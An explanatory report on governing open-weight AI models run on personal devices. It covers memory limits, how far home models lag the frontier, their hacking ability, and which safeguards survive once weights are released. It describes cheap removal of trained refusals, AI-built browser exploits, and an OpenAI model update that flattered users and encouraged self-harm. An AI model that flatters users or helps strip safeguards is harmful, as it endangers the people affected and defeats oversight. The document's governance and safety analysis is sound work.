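# Governing open-weight AI models that run on people's own devices

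## What changes when a powerful open-weight model runs on a consumer device?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download, run and alter it. Most people know AI through closed models, which stay on servers belonging to the developer or a partner and which people use over the internet. Some open-weight models are small enough to run on a consumer device, meaning a phone, laptop or desktop PC that a private person can buy, including a PC with a top gaming graphics card. Local deployment means running a model on hardware the user controls, without a provider seeing how it is used.

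Local deployment matters to law and policy because most AI rules assume that a company stands between the model and its user. The company can watch for misuse, and a government can find the company. In a literature review, *Local AI Governance*, Sokhansanj (2025) found that scholars of AI policy often make this assumption without stating it, and take for granted that AI runs in data centres. Regulators can at least partly see what happens in a data centre, but it is much harder for them to see what runs on a laptop in someone's home.

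### Weights, and what people do with them

The models at issue are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fairly short program that applies them to the user's text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines parameters as numerical components, learned from data, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Weights are the parameters that represent the strength of the connections inside the model's network. Nearly all parameters are weights, so people tend to use the two words as synonyms. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size and often appears in its name. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, has 31 billion parameters.

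Training sets a model's weights, and for a leading model it costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, called inference, costs a tiny fraction of that for a single answer. Once the weights are published, anyone with the file can use the model without paying to train it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on additional data. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but it can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

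"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", though news reports often use the two interchangeably. An open-source model comes with its code, data and documentation, under terms that let anyone use and change it for any purpose. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models, which popularised the field, usually don't qualify because their licence restricts use and Meta withholds the training code. Someone who only wants to run or alter a model at home mainly needs the weights.

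One way developers and hobbyists run more capable models on small machines is quantization, which rounds each weight so that it takes fewer bits to store. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits. According to Mistral AI's explainer *Concept Deep Dive*, rounding to 8 bits reduces quality little or not at all, while most models degrade considerably below 4 bits. Some developers now simulate the rounding during training so that the model learns to compensate for it.

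Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used outputs from R1, which needs several servers in its original form, to fine-tune much smaller Llama and Qwen models. This gave some of R1's skill to models that an ordinary user could run on their own device.

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups called "experts", and a gating mechanism picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese open-weight model, uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. This saves computation but does not by itself save memory, since the next token may use different experts. Google warns that its 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model activates only 4 billion parameters per token but needs all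 26 billion loaded. Sokhansanj describes a partial workaround, software that keeps some of the model in the graphics card's own memory and the rest in ordinary RAM, which is much cheaper.

### The memory arithmetic

Memory is the first thing that decides whether a model will run on a given device. The basic sum is short:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The weights of a model with 32 billion parameters take up 16 GB at 4 bits each. NVIDIA's product page for the *GeForce RTX 5090*, the top gaming card, lists 32 GB of memory, so the weights would fill half of it. At 16 bits, the same model would need 64 GB and would not fit. Published figures for real models are slightly higher because they include some overhead. Google gives 69.9 GB for Gemma 4 31B at 16 bits and 17.5 GB at 4 bits. The smallest Gemma 4, which Google built for phones, needs about 1.1 GB in its mobile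 version.

A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, about as much as sixteen of those gaming cards hold together. Anyone can download models of this size, including Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) series. Kimi K3, which its developer already ships at 4 bits, comes to about 1,400 GB.

A model also needs memory beyond what its weights take up. While generating text, it keeps a record of the conversation so far, which grows with every token. University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* gives figures for an older Google model. The 27-billion-parameter version takes 16.2 GB for its weights at 4 bits. A conversation of about 4,000 tokens adds 1.4 GB, and one of 32,000 tokens adds 11.2 GB, for a total of 27.4 GB. At 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, the total reaches 61 GB, according to University of Virginia's *GPU Memory Requirements*.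 A 32 GB card can therefore hold the model and a long document, but not the longest text the model can read at once. Newer designs use less memory. The Kaitchup's *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B*, a technical newsletter article, puts Gemma 4 31B at 37 to 40 GB with its full context of 262,144 tokens, and finds that storing the record at 8 bits brings the total within 32 GB.

A model that fits in memory may still be too slow to use, because the machine has to read the active weights to produce each token. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, the main download site for open-weight models, reports that a conventional 70-billion-parameter model generates 8 to 12 tokens a second on a top-end MacBook Pro. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model with about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters active, generates 40 to 60 on the same kind of machine.

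Larger models now fit on consumer devices, mostly because of better software rather than hardware. The maximum memory in a MacBook Pro stayed at 128 GB from May 2024 to May 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, would need 142 GB at a uniform 4 bits. A programmer reduced this to 80.8 GB by storing most of the experts at about 2 bits and keeping the more sensitive parts at 8. The average is about 2.3 bits per parameter, well below the level at which Mistral AI's explainer predicts serious damage, though the reported loss of quality was only somewhat larger than at 4 bits. In November 2026, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Edge0-145B, el software que mueve 145.000 millones en un portátil* that new software runs a model with 145 billion parameters on a laptop with a peak memory use of 29 GB. At 4 bits, that model would need 72.5 GB. If the reported figure holds up, the software must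 either use far fewer bits or leave much of the model outside memory until it needs it. The 4-bit calculation is a good first guide to what a home machine can run, but software can reduce the memory a model needs.

### Open-weight does not mean home-sized

A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, but whether it can run at home depends on the size of the file and the user's hardware. For example, the laboratory Thinking Machines released two open-weight models within weeks of each other in November 2026. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Mini has 26 billion parameters and runs on a Mac with 32 GB of memory. The other model, Small, has 594 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware.

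Releasing a giant open-weight model does not put its full abilities on every laptop, but people on both sides of the debate confuse release with use on consumer devices. Bengio and colleagues' estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones compares leading models of any size, so it does not measure the lag for models that fit on a consumer device. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They expect the added risk at the frontier, meaning the best capability available from any model at a given date, to lie mainly with well-resourced actors.

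A model's size is only a partial safeguard. A model too big to run in any home can still be used to train smaller ones, somebody may find a way to compress it, and anyone with a credit card can rent a server to run it. Size still helps regulators, because models this large run in data centres, which need investment, a physical site and an owner who can be identified and located. That makes data centres a chokepoint, a place in the supply chain where a rule can work by binding only a few parties.

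### Who can see, refuse, update or withdraw the model

There are, then, three ordinary ways to use a capable model, and they leave very different people in charge.

| | Developer's own service | Open weights on a rented server | Open weights on the user's own device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the use? | The developer | The hosting company, if it runs the model for the customer; less so if it only rents out the machine | Only the user, unless someone breaks into the device |
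| Who can refuse it? | The developer, through trained refusals, filters and account bans | The host, under its own terms | No outside party; trained refusals last until someone removes them |
| Who can update the model? | The developer, for all users at once | The host or its customer | The user, who may decline |
| Who can withdraw it? | The developer | The host, on its own machines only | Nobody but the user |

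The middle column, where a company other than the developer hosts the model, is easy to overlook. The chipmaker NVIDIA, for example, offers Kimi K3 as a trial service under its own terms, although it neither owns nor developed the model. NVIDIA controls that service and Moonshot AI does not, so a regulator who wanted a log of the use, or wanted to stop it, could contact NVIDIA. OpenAI likewise leaves the hosting of its open-weight models to others. It does not offer them in ChatGPT or through its API, and users choose where to host them.

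Tse and colleagues note that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer observe use, limit how many requests a person makes, shut a misused account or roll back a release. It also cannot ensure that AI-generated text and images carry a label. A closed provider can add a watermark as the output leaves its servers, but a person running the model at home can skip that step. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that if attackers fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, the company can neither add protections afterwards nor revoke access.

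Flaws also become harder to fix. When a closed model has a dangerous flaw, its host can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the files, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward.

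The control described in the first column is limited. Tse and colleagues concede that closed providers see little of what customers do with the outputs, and that customers who pay to fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes override its guardrails too. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, though, a closed provider that discovers the abuse can still act on it.

Many users want the same features that trouble regulators. Sokhansanj cites researchers who used local models to strip patients' names from radiology reports, and lawyers who fear that a cloud provider's logs could expose confidential advice. A local model also works without an internet connection, and no provider can raise its price, change its behaviour or discontinue it. People who depend on a particular model may care most that it can't be discontinued.

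### The safety concern and the objections to central control

People who propose tighter control worry that capable models will be used without oversight. Someone planning a cyberattack, a fraud or, in the worst case, a biological weapon could take a capable open-weight model, remove its safeguards (the measures meant to stop harmful use) and work with it unobserved. If the model turned out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, nobody could recall it. In 2025, *AI could become "lighter" and run on commonly held devices*, a note from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, raised the possibility that small models without safety measures could spread widely without any authority knowing. How serious this concern is for a given model depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make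 possible. The concern is about a small number of motivated people, since most users have neither the skill nor the wish to misuse a model in this way.

Central control would mean letting developers or public authorities decide which weights people may have, or what they may do with them. Critics object that it comes too late or cannot work, because capable weights are already public and no authority can police what runs on private machines. They also object that it is paternalistic to make adults get permission to use a tool on their own computers, and that a few companies and authorities would have the power to decide who gets a capable model.

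## How capable are the models people can run at home?

A PC with a top gaming card can run models that roughly match the world's best from about a year earlier, at least on standard tests. Most estimates put the strongest open-weight models four to ten months behind the frontier, but those models do not fit on a gaming card. There is less evidence about the models in between, which need a laptop or desktop costing several thousand dollars.

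### What one gaming card can run

The most direct measurement of the models home hardware can run comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In August 2025, it estimated that capabilities reach models that fit on NVIDIA's best gaming card 6 to 12 months after they appear at the frontier, depending on the test.

Epoch AI first calculated the largest model each card could hold, assuming weights stored at about 4 bits each, a conversation of 8,000 tokens and some overhead. The limit was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090. Epoch AI then collected scores for the best open-weight models under those limits, fitted one trend line to these scores and another to those of frontier models, and measured the average time gap between the two lines.

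| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite score that includes the next two tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which model's answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's closed model o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. In July 2025, EXAONE 4.0 32B, an open-weight model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74%.

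The lag is longest on the test where people judge the answers, and the shorter lags on other tests may be less reliable. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for specific benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, from August 2025, may be an example in Epoch's data. It scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, far above the 36% of Google's Gemma 2 27B from a year earlier, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where the older and much larger model scored 57%. The scores come from several sources, so differences in how people ran the tests may explain part of this, but a high score on one test doesn't mean that a small model has improved across the board.

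Two of the study's assumptions affect its estimate of the lag in opposite directions. It counted only models that fit entirely in the card's own memory, but users who accept slower or rougher output can run larger ones, which Epoch AI thinks would shorten the lag modestly. But "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens per answer. The record of the conversation then takes up about 15 GB instead of under 7, and by the same arithmetic the largest model an RTX 5090 can hold drops from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

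A model a year behind the frontier can still be very capable. GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA-Diamond in June 2023, less than half of what EXAONE scored on a single gaming card two years later. Some tasks need a fixed level of skill, such as summarising a contract or finding a certain kind of bug, and home models can do them once they reach that level, however far ahead the frontier is. The lag matters more in a contest like cybersecurity, where defenders can use the better models before home models catch up.

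### Why other estimates range from four months to ten

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its work on the subject, includes several newer studies up to late October 2026 but no repeat of the gaming-card measurement. The closest to an update is a May 2026 comparison that covers open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found that the best of them had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, which combines many benchmarks, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leading open-weight model in the data was Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter series.

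The same data allow a rough check on home-sized models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters according to Epoch AI's table, and a model of that size would fit on a 32 GB card at 4 bits. It scored 144.9 on the index. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so Qwen 3.5 Flash was at least ten months behind. The two scores' margins of error overlap, and the tests used the version on Alibaba's servers, which probably does slightly better than a compressed copy would at home. Still, a lag of ten months is near the top of the range from August 2025, so there is no sign here that home-sized models have been catching up.

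The measured lag also depends on how "catching up" is defined. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. An open-weight model could therefore count as caught up with a slightly lower score. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew from four months to six.

The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot look up. This is probably because developers of open-weight models train towards the public tests or let some of the questions slip into the training data. Part of the difference may also come from hosting faults. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret,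 and those companies sometimes serve open-weight models with subtle faults. Epoch AI also notes that closed laboratories do not always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than public comparisons suggest.

If developers tune small models to public tests even more than large ones, models small enough to run at home probably lag by more than a year on unfamiliar work.

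### What moves capability onto smaller machines

Models of a given size keep improving, partly because of better training. In August 2026 Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with about 753 billion parameters. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in the German trade press, reports that the model uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that all of the improvement came from further training. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 needs no more memory than GLM-5.2.

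Distillation has a similar effect. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored 62%, and it fits on the same graphics card.

Mixture-of-experts models are better suited to computers with plenty of slower memory, such as a high-end Mac, than to gaming cards. They read only a small part of their weights for each token. GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, uses 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters at a time. On a gaming card, memory is the main limit, and these models tend to do worse than conventional ones with the same total number of parameters.

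Whether such a model fits on a home device at all depends on quantization, which compresses it. *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models locally, lists the size of each compressed version and how often it picks the same next token as the 642 GB original.

| Nominal precision | File size | Same next token as the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 93 GB | 71% |
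| 2-bit | 109 GB | 78% |
| 3-bit | 120 GB | 82% |
| 4-bit | 200 GB | 92% |

The 3-bit version fits on a top-end MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, but leaves little room for a long conversation or other programs. The labels are approximate, since the "1-bit" file works out at about 2.3 bits per parameter. The percentages do not translate directly into skill. A different token may be an equally good word, but in a long task a few wrong choices can lead to further mistakes. Unsloth writes that the model rivals Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's closed models, on coding and agentic benchmarks, but it does not give scores on those benchmarks for the compressed versions people would run at home.

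Software can also make a model faster after its release. About a week after GLM-5.3-Flash came out, Unsloth had made it up to 3.3 times faster in long conversations. Hardware has also improved, in larger but less frequent steps. The RTX 5090 has 8 GB more memory than the RTX 4090, which raised Epoch AI's limit on model size by 12 billion parameters.

### What holds it back

Size is still the main limit on which models people can run at home. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with unusually strong hacking skills, and gave it only to selected partners. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, guessed that an open model of that kind would have something like 8 trillion parameters. He based this on outside estimates that leading models had 3 to 5 trillion and on Mythos's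 price, which was five times that of Anthropic's next model down. He estimated that serving a model of that size would take around 100 of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chips, at about $10,000 a day. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 125 top gaming cards.

Lambert asked readers not to treat these numbers as ground truth, and Anthropic has not published the model's size. A bigger problem is that he estimated the hardware for a model of one particular size, while smaller models can acquire the same skill. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic's own researchers, describes GLM-5.3 as similarly good at building complete attacks without human help, although it has less than a tenth of the parameters Lambert guessed for Mythos. Lambert had allowed for this, since he suspected that most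 of the hacking skill came from training on code, much of which is public, and he expected open-weight models to stay fairly close to the frontier in that narrow field.

Speed also limits what people can do with models at home, especially with agents, which work through long tasks on their own. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, a programmer's blog post from September 2026, cites a test in which GLM-5.3-Flash produced about 20 tokens a second on an NVIDIA card costing around $6,000. That is fast enough for a chat, but an agent may go through 100 million tokens in a single run of a demanding security test. Much of that is text the model reads, which is faster than writing, but if the model wrote even a tenth of the total, the run would take almost six days on the home machine. A hosting company can spread the same work over many chips.

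Price limits how many people have the hardware. The blog post puts a machine that can run GLM-5.3-Flash at $5,000 to $15,000. A determined individual could afford that, but it is well above what most people spend on a computer.

### How well open-weight models can hack

The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on hacking. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before its release. The institute also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier.

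In 2025 the same institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

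GLM-5.3 then made much of that jump within five months of Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that, in a test based on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In a harder test with 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, the success rates were 4% for GLM-5.3 and 6% for Mythos Preview, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open-weight models. However, Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, which sells no products, also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

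Wider comparisons give a slightly longer lag. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes Epoch AI's hacking index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of building attacks. In October 2026, the index placed GLM-5.3 level with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. A separate Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks put open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The best models have also improved since April. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to jyn.dev.

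An experiment with real software gives a better idea of what these scores mean. Developers of open-source programs often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for the Firefox browser. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. An attack let a malicious web page read files on a visitor's computer.

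The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, so the $1,000 figure excludes much of the preparation. They spent a similar amount on Chrome and failed, but they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger models. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the team reported it.

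Ament and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 through hosting companies in their experiment, not on a home computer. The model would not fit on a gaming PC or a laptop. Its most compressed version needs 217 GB, and its 4-bit version needs 467 GB. KIberblick calculates that the 4-bit version would just fit on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, a desktop that costs a little over 10,000 euros. KIberblick argues that the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest, because someone who can afford that machine could also have paid for online access to a closed model. Renting access to an open-weight model is also cheap. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. An attacker would buy the hardware mainly to work unobserved and without the risk of losing an account.

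The evidence is much weaker for models that fit on a laptop or an ordinary desktop. jyn.dev argues that GLM-5.3-Flash already puts dangerous hacking within reach of private individuals, but the author had no cyber scores for it and assumed that it would perform about as well as the full GLM-5.3 or slightly worse. The assumption is plausible because Unsloth reports that Flash outperforms GLM-5.2 in general. If Flash also outperforms GLM-5.2 at hacking, and if it keeps that skill when compressed to 3 bits, a 128 GB laptop can already run a model with hacking ability close to that of the one the UK institute tested in July. Both conditions still need testing. A compressed model is most likely to fail in long attacks, where small errors accumulate.

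### When home machines might reach the mid-2026 frontier

If the lag is still 6 to 12 months, as it was in August 2025, models that run on a single gaming card will match the frontier models of June 2026 on standard tests between December 2026 and June 2027. The rough check with Qwen 3.5 Flash suggests the later half of that period, and matching them on unfamiliar work would probably take longer. A laptop with 16 GB of memory can hold a model at most about half as large as the card can, so it would reach that level later than the card, while a 128 GB laptop could reach it sooner.

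This projection assumes that developers will keep publishing strong small models and that training methods will keep improving at the same pace. It also assumes a steady lag, and the evidence on that is mixed. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models that can run on a gaming graphics card were gaining 125 points a year in LM Arena's ratings, while frontier models were gaining 80. At those rates, the gap would close over time. But Epoch's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models of any size has since grown slightly, from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The UK institute, however, found that the lag in hacking ability had shrunk.

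jyn.dev made a bolder forecast in September 2026: a GLM model at the level of GPT-6 Astra was likely within a year. The author reasoned that GLM models had historically lagged OpenAI and Anthropic by 3 to 6 months and saw no sign of progress slowing. The forecast does not specify the model's size. If an Astra-level GLM turned out as large as GLM-5.3, most people could use it only on rented servers until someone distilled or compressed it.

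## Which safeguards survive once someone has the weights?

Most safeguards on a commercial AI model run on the host's servers, so a downloaded copy comes without them. Trained refusals are part of the weights and come with the copy, but its user can remove them. The most durable safeguard researchers have tested is keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. This makes misuse harder, though someone who already has suitable data may be able to undo it for less than $100.

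### Safeguards that need a host

A host can monitor how a model is used, update it for everyone and withdraw it, but nobody can do these things with copies that people have downloaded. Other safeguards survive to varying degrees.

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | They work until someone removes them |
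| Input and output filters | Separate programs screen prompts and answers | The user can switch them off or never install them |
| Account checks | The host verifies customers and bans abusers | There is no account |
| Rate limits | The host caps how much each customer can use | Only the speed of the hardware limits use |

Anyone who has the weights can remove trained refusals cheaply. Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to, because others have shared altered copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face offers thousands of models with their guardrails removed, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may make it less safe without knowing.

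Refusals still limit what people get from an unaltered model, but not reliably. In an informal test in May 2025, Sokhansanj tried a few harmful prompts on local and cloud models. The local models generally refused a request for violent content but complied with one for false election information, which nearly all the cloud services refused. A version of Alibaba's Qwen with its refusals removed complied with the violent request too.

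Some developers, including Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, have released "guard" models alongside their weights to screen prompts and answers for harmful content. These are useful to a school or business that wants a safe chatbot. Tse and colleagues add that guard models prevent accidental misuse and deter unskilled attackers, but a user who doesn't want one can leave it out.

Updates and withdrawal matter most when a flaw turns up after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same if a flaw turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million monthly downloads on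 Hugging Face. Sokhansanj describes a model, fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously hateful internet forum, that remained available elsewhere after Hugging Face took it down.

A developer can delay losing control of a model by releasing it in stages. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it publishes the weights, a developer has all the safeguards of a hosted model and can learn how people misuse it. But staging does not remove a dangerous skill from the weights. Ament and colleagues built their Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3 after its staged release.

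### The assumption that someone can see the model

Sokhansanj argues that technical safeguards, like AI policy, are built on the assumption that AI runs on visible hardware. Safety training, for example, relies on users being unable to retrain a model and then run it out of sight. The authorities would have to monitor personal computers to find out whether the owner of a local model was analysing confidential records or making deepfakes. Sokhansanj considers such monitoring impractical and a violation of individual rights.

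Sokhansanj makes a strong case about what regulators cannot see, but does not establish how much harm they miss. He concedes that misuse of local models is hard to trace, that most research has looked at closed models, and that the evidence on local AI is therefore limited and relies on extrapolation. Many of the cases in the review involve OpenAI's hosted models. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-backed groups, including Russian and North Korean ones, had tried to use GPT-4 for hacking. The companies could report this because the model ran on servers they controlled. Sokhansanj also cites a report that found generative AI in use in 80% of the countries that held elections in 2024, but the researchers could not identify most of the models. The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that local misuse is rare and no evidence that it is common.

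The clearest documented harm involves image generators rather than language models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Internet scans can detect a small part of the self-hosted use of language models. Ollama is a free program that lets people run open-weight models on their own machines, and some users leave it open to requests from the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by a security company's research arm, SentinelLABS, with the scanning firm Censys, reports 175,108 such machines in 130 countries. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* adds that the scan ran for 293 days and that about 23,000 machines accounted for most of the activity. That is close to the 21,100 machines found on a single day in Censys' *Ollama Drama*. The 175,108 figure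 includes every machine that was reachable at some point during the scan, so the number online at once is probably nearer 20,000.

Neither number measures how many people run models at home. Many of the machines in the one-day count belonged to cloud companies such as Amazon and OVH, so they were rented servers rather than home computers. A laptop that accepts requests only from its owner does not show up in a scan. Download counts cover more of the use, but one person may download a file many times and never run it. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people use local models, let alone how many misuse them.

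### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Since a developer can't control a model after releasing its weights, researchers have looked for safeguards built into the model itself. The most promising is to filter the training data. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. If the developer removes the documents on a dangerous subject beforehand, the model never learns the subject, and an attacker who wants that knowledge from the model has to teach it to the model first. "Unlearning" methods, which developers apply after pretraining, tend to hide knowledge rather than remove it, so a little further training can bring it back.

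O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and used questions on related but fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for it.

The filter had two steps. First, software searched every document for words on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from biology papers. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to need further review. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classified the rest to determine which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every document the blocklist flagged, or 8 to 9% of the total.

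The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on open-ended biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on biology papers. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards applied after pretraining.

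The main limit of filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Someone running a model at home could paste in a scientific paper or connect the model to a search engine, so filtering does little to protect information that is easy to find. The researchers could block this by adding a second safeguard that disrupts the model's processing when a forbidden subject comes up, but no combination they tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

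It is still unclear how much a search engine makes up for missing knowledge. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of language models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would still be less useful for a long, difficult project than a model that had learned the subject. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

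### How much it costs to undo a filter

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much. Anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable data and the skill to use it. The data and skill may be the real obstacles, since the dataset and tests O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to create.

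Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins but changed little on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost ability, which for the largest model cost $47 to $79 in rented chip time. The researchers already had this data because they had removed it themselves. Filtering is a much stronger safeguard when an attacker has to find and assemble the missing data than when the data are public and already organised.

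Two other experiments, both using medicine as a harmless stand-in, suggest that developers can improve on simple filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word pieces instead of whole documents, so they kept more of the useful text. An unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, to predict medical text equally well. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models.

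*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting some of the filtered-out medical text. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring it to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. Suppression therefore raised the amount of text needed twentyfold, but 2 million tokens is still only about as much text as sixteen long novels.

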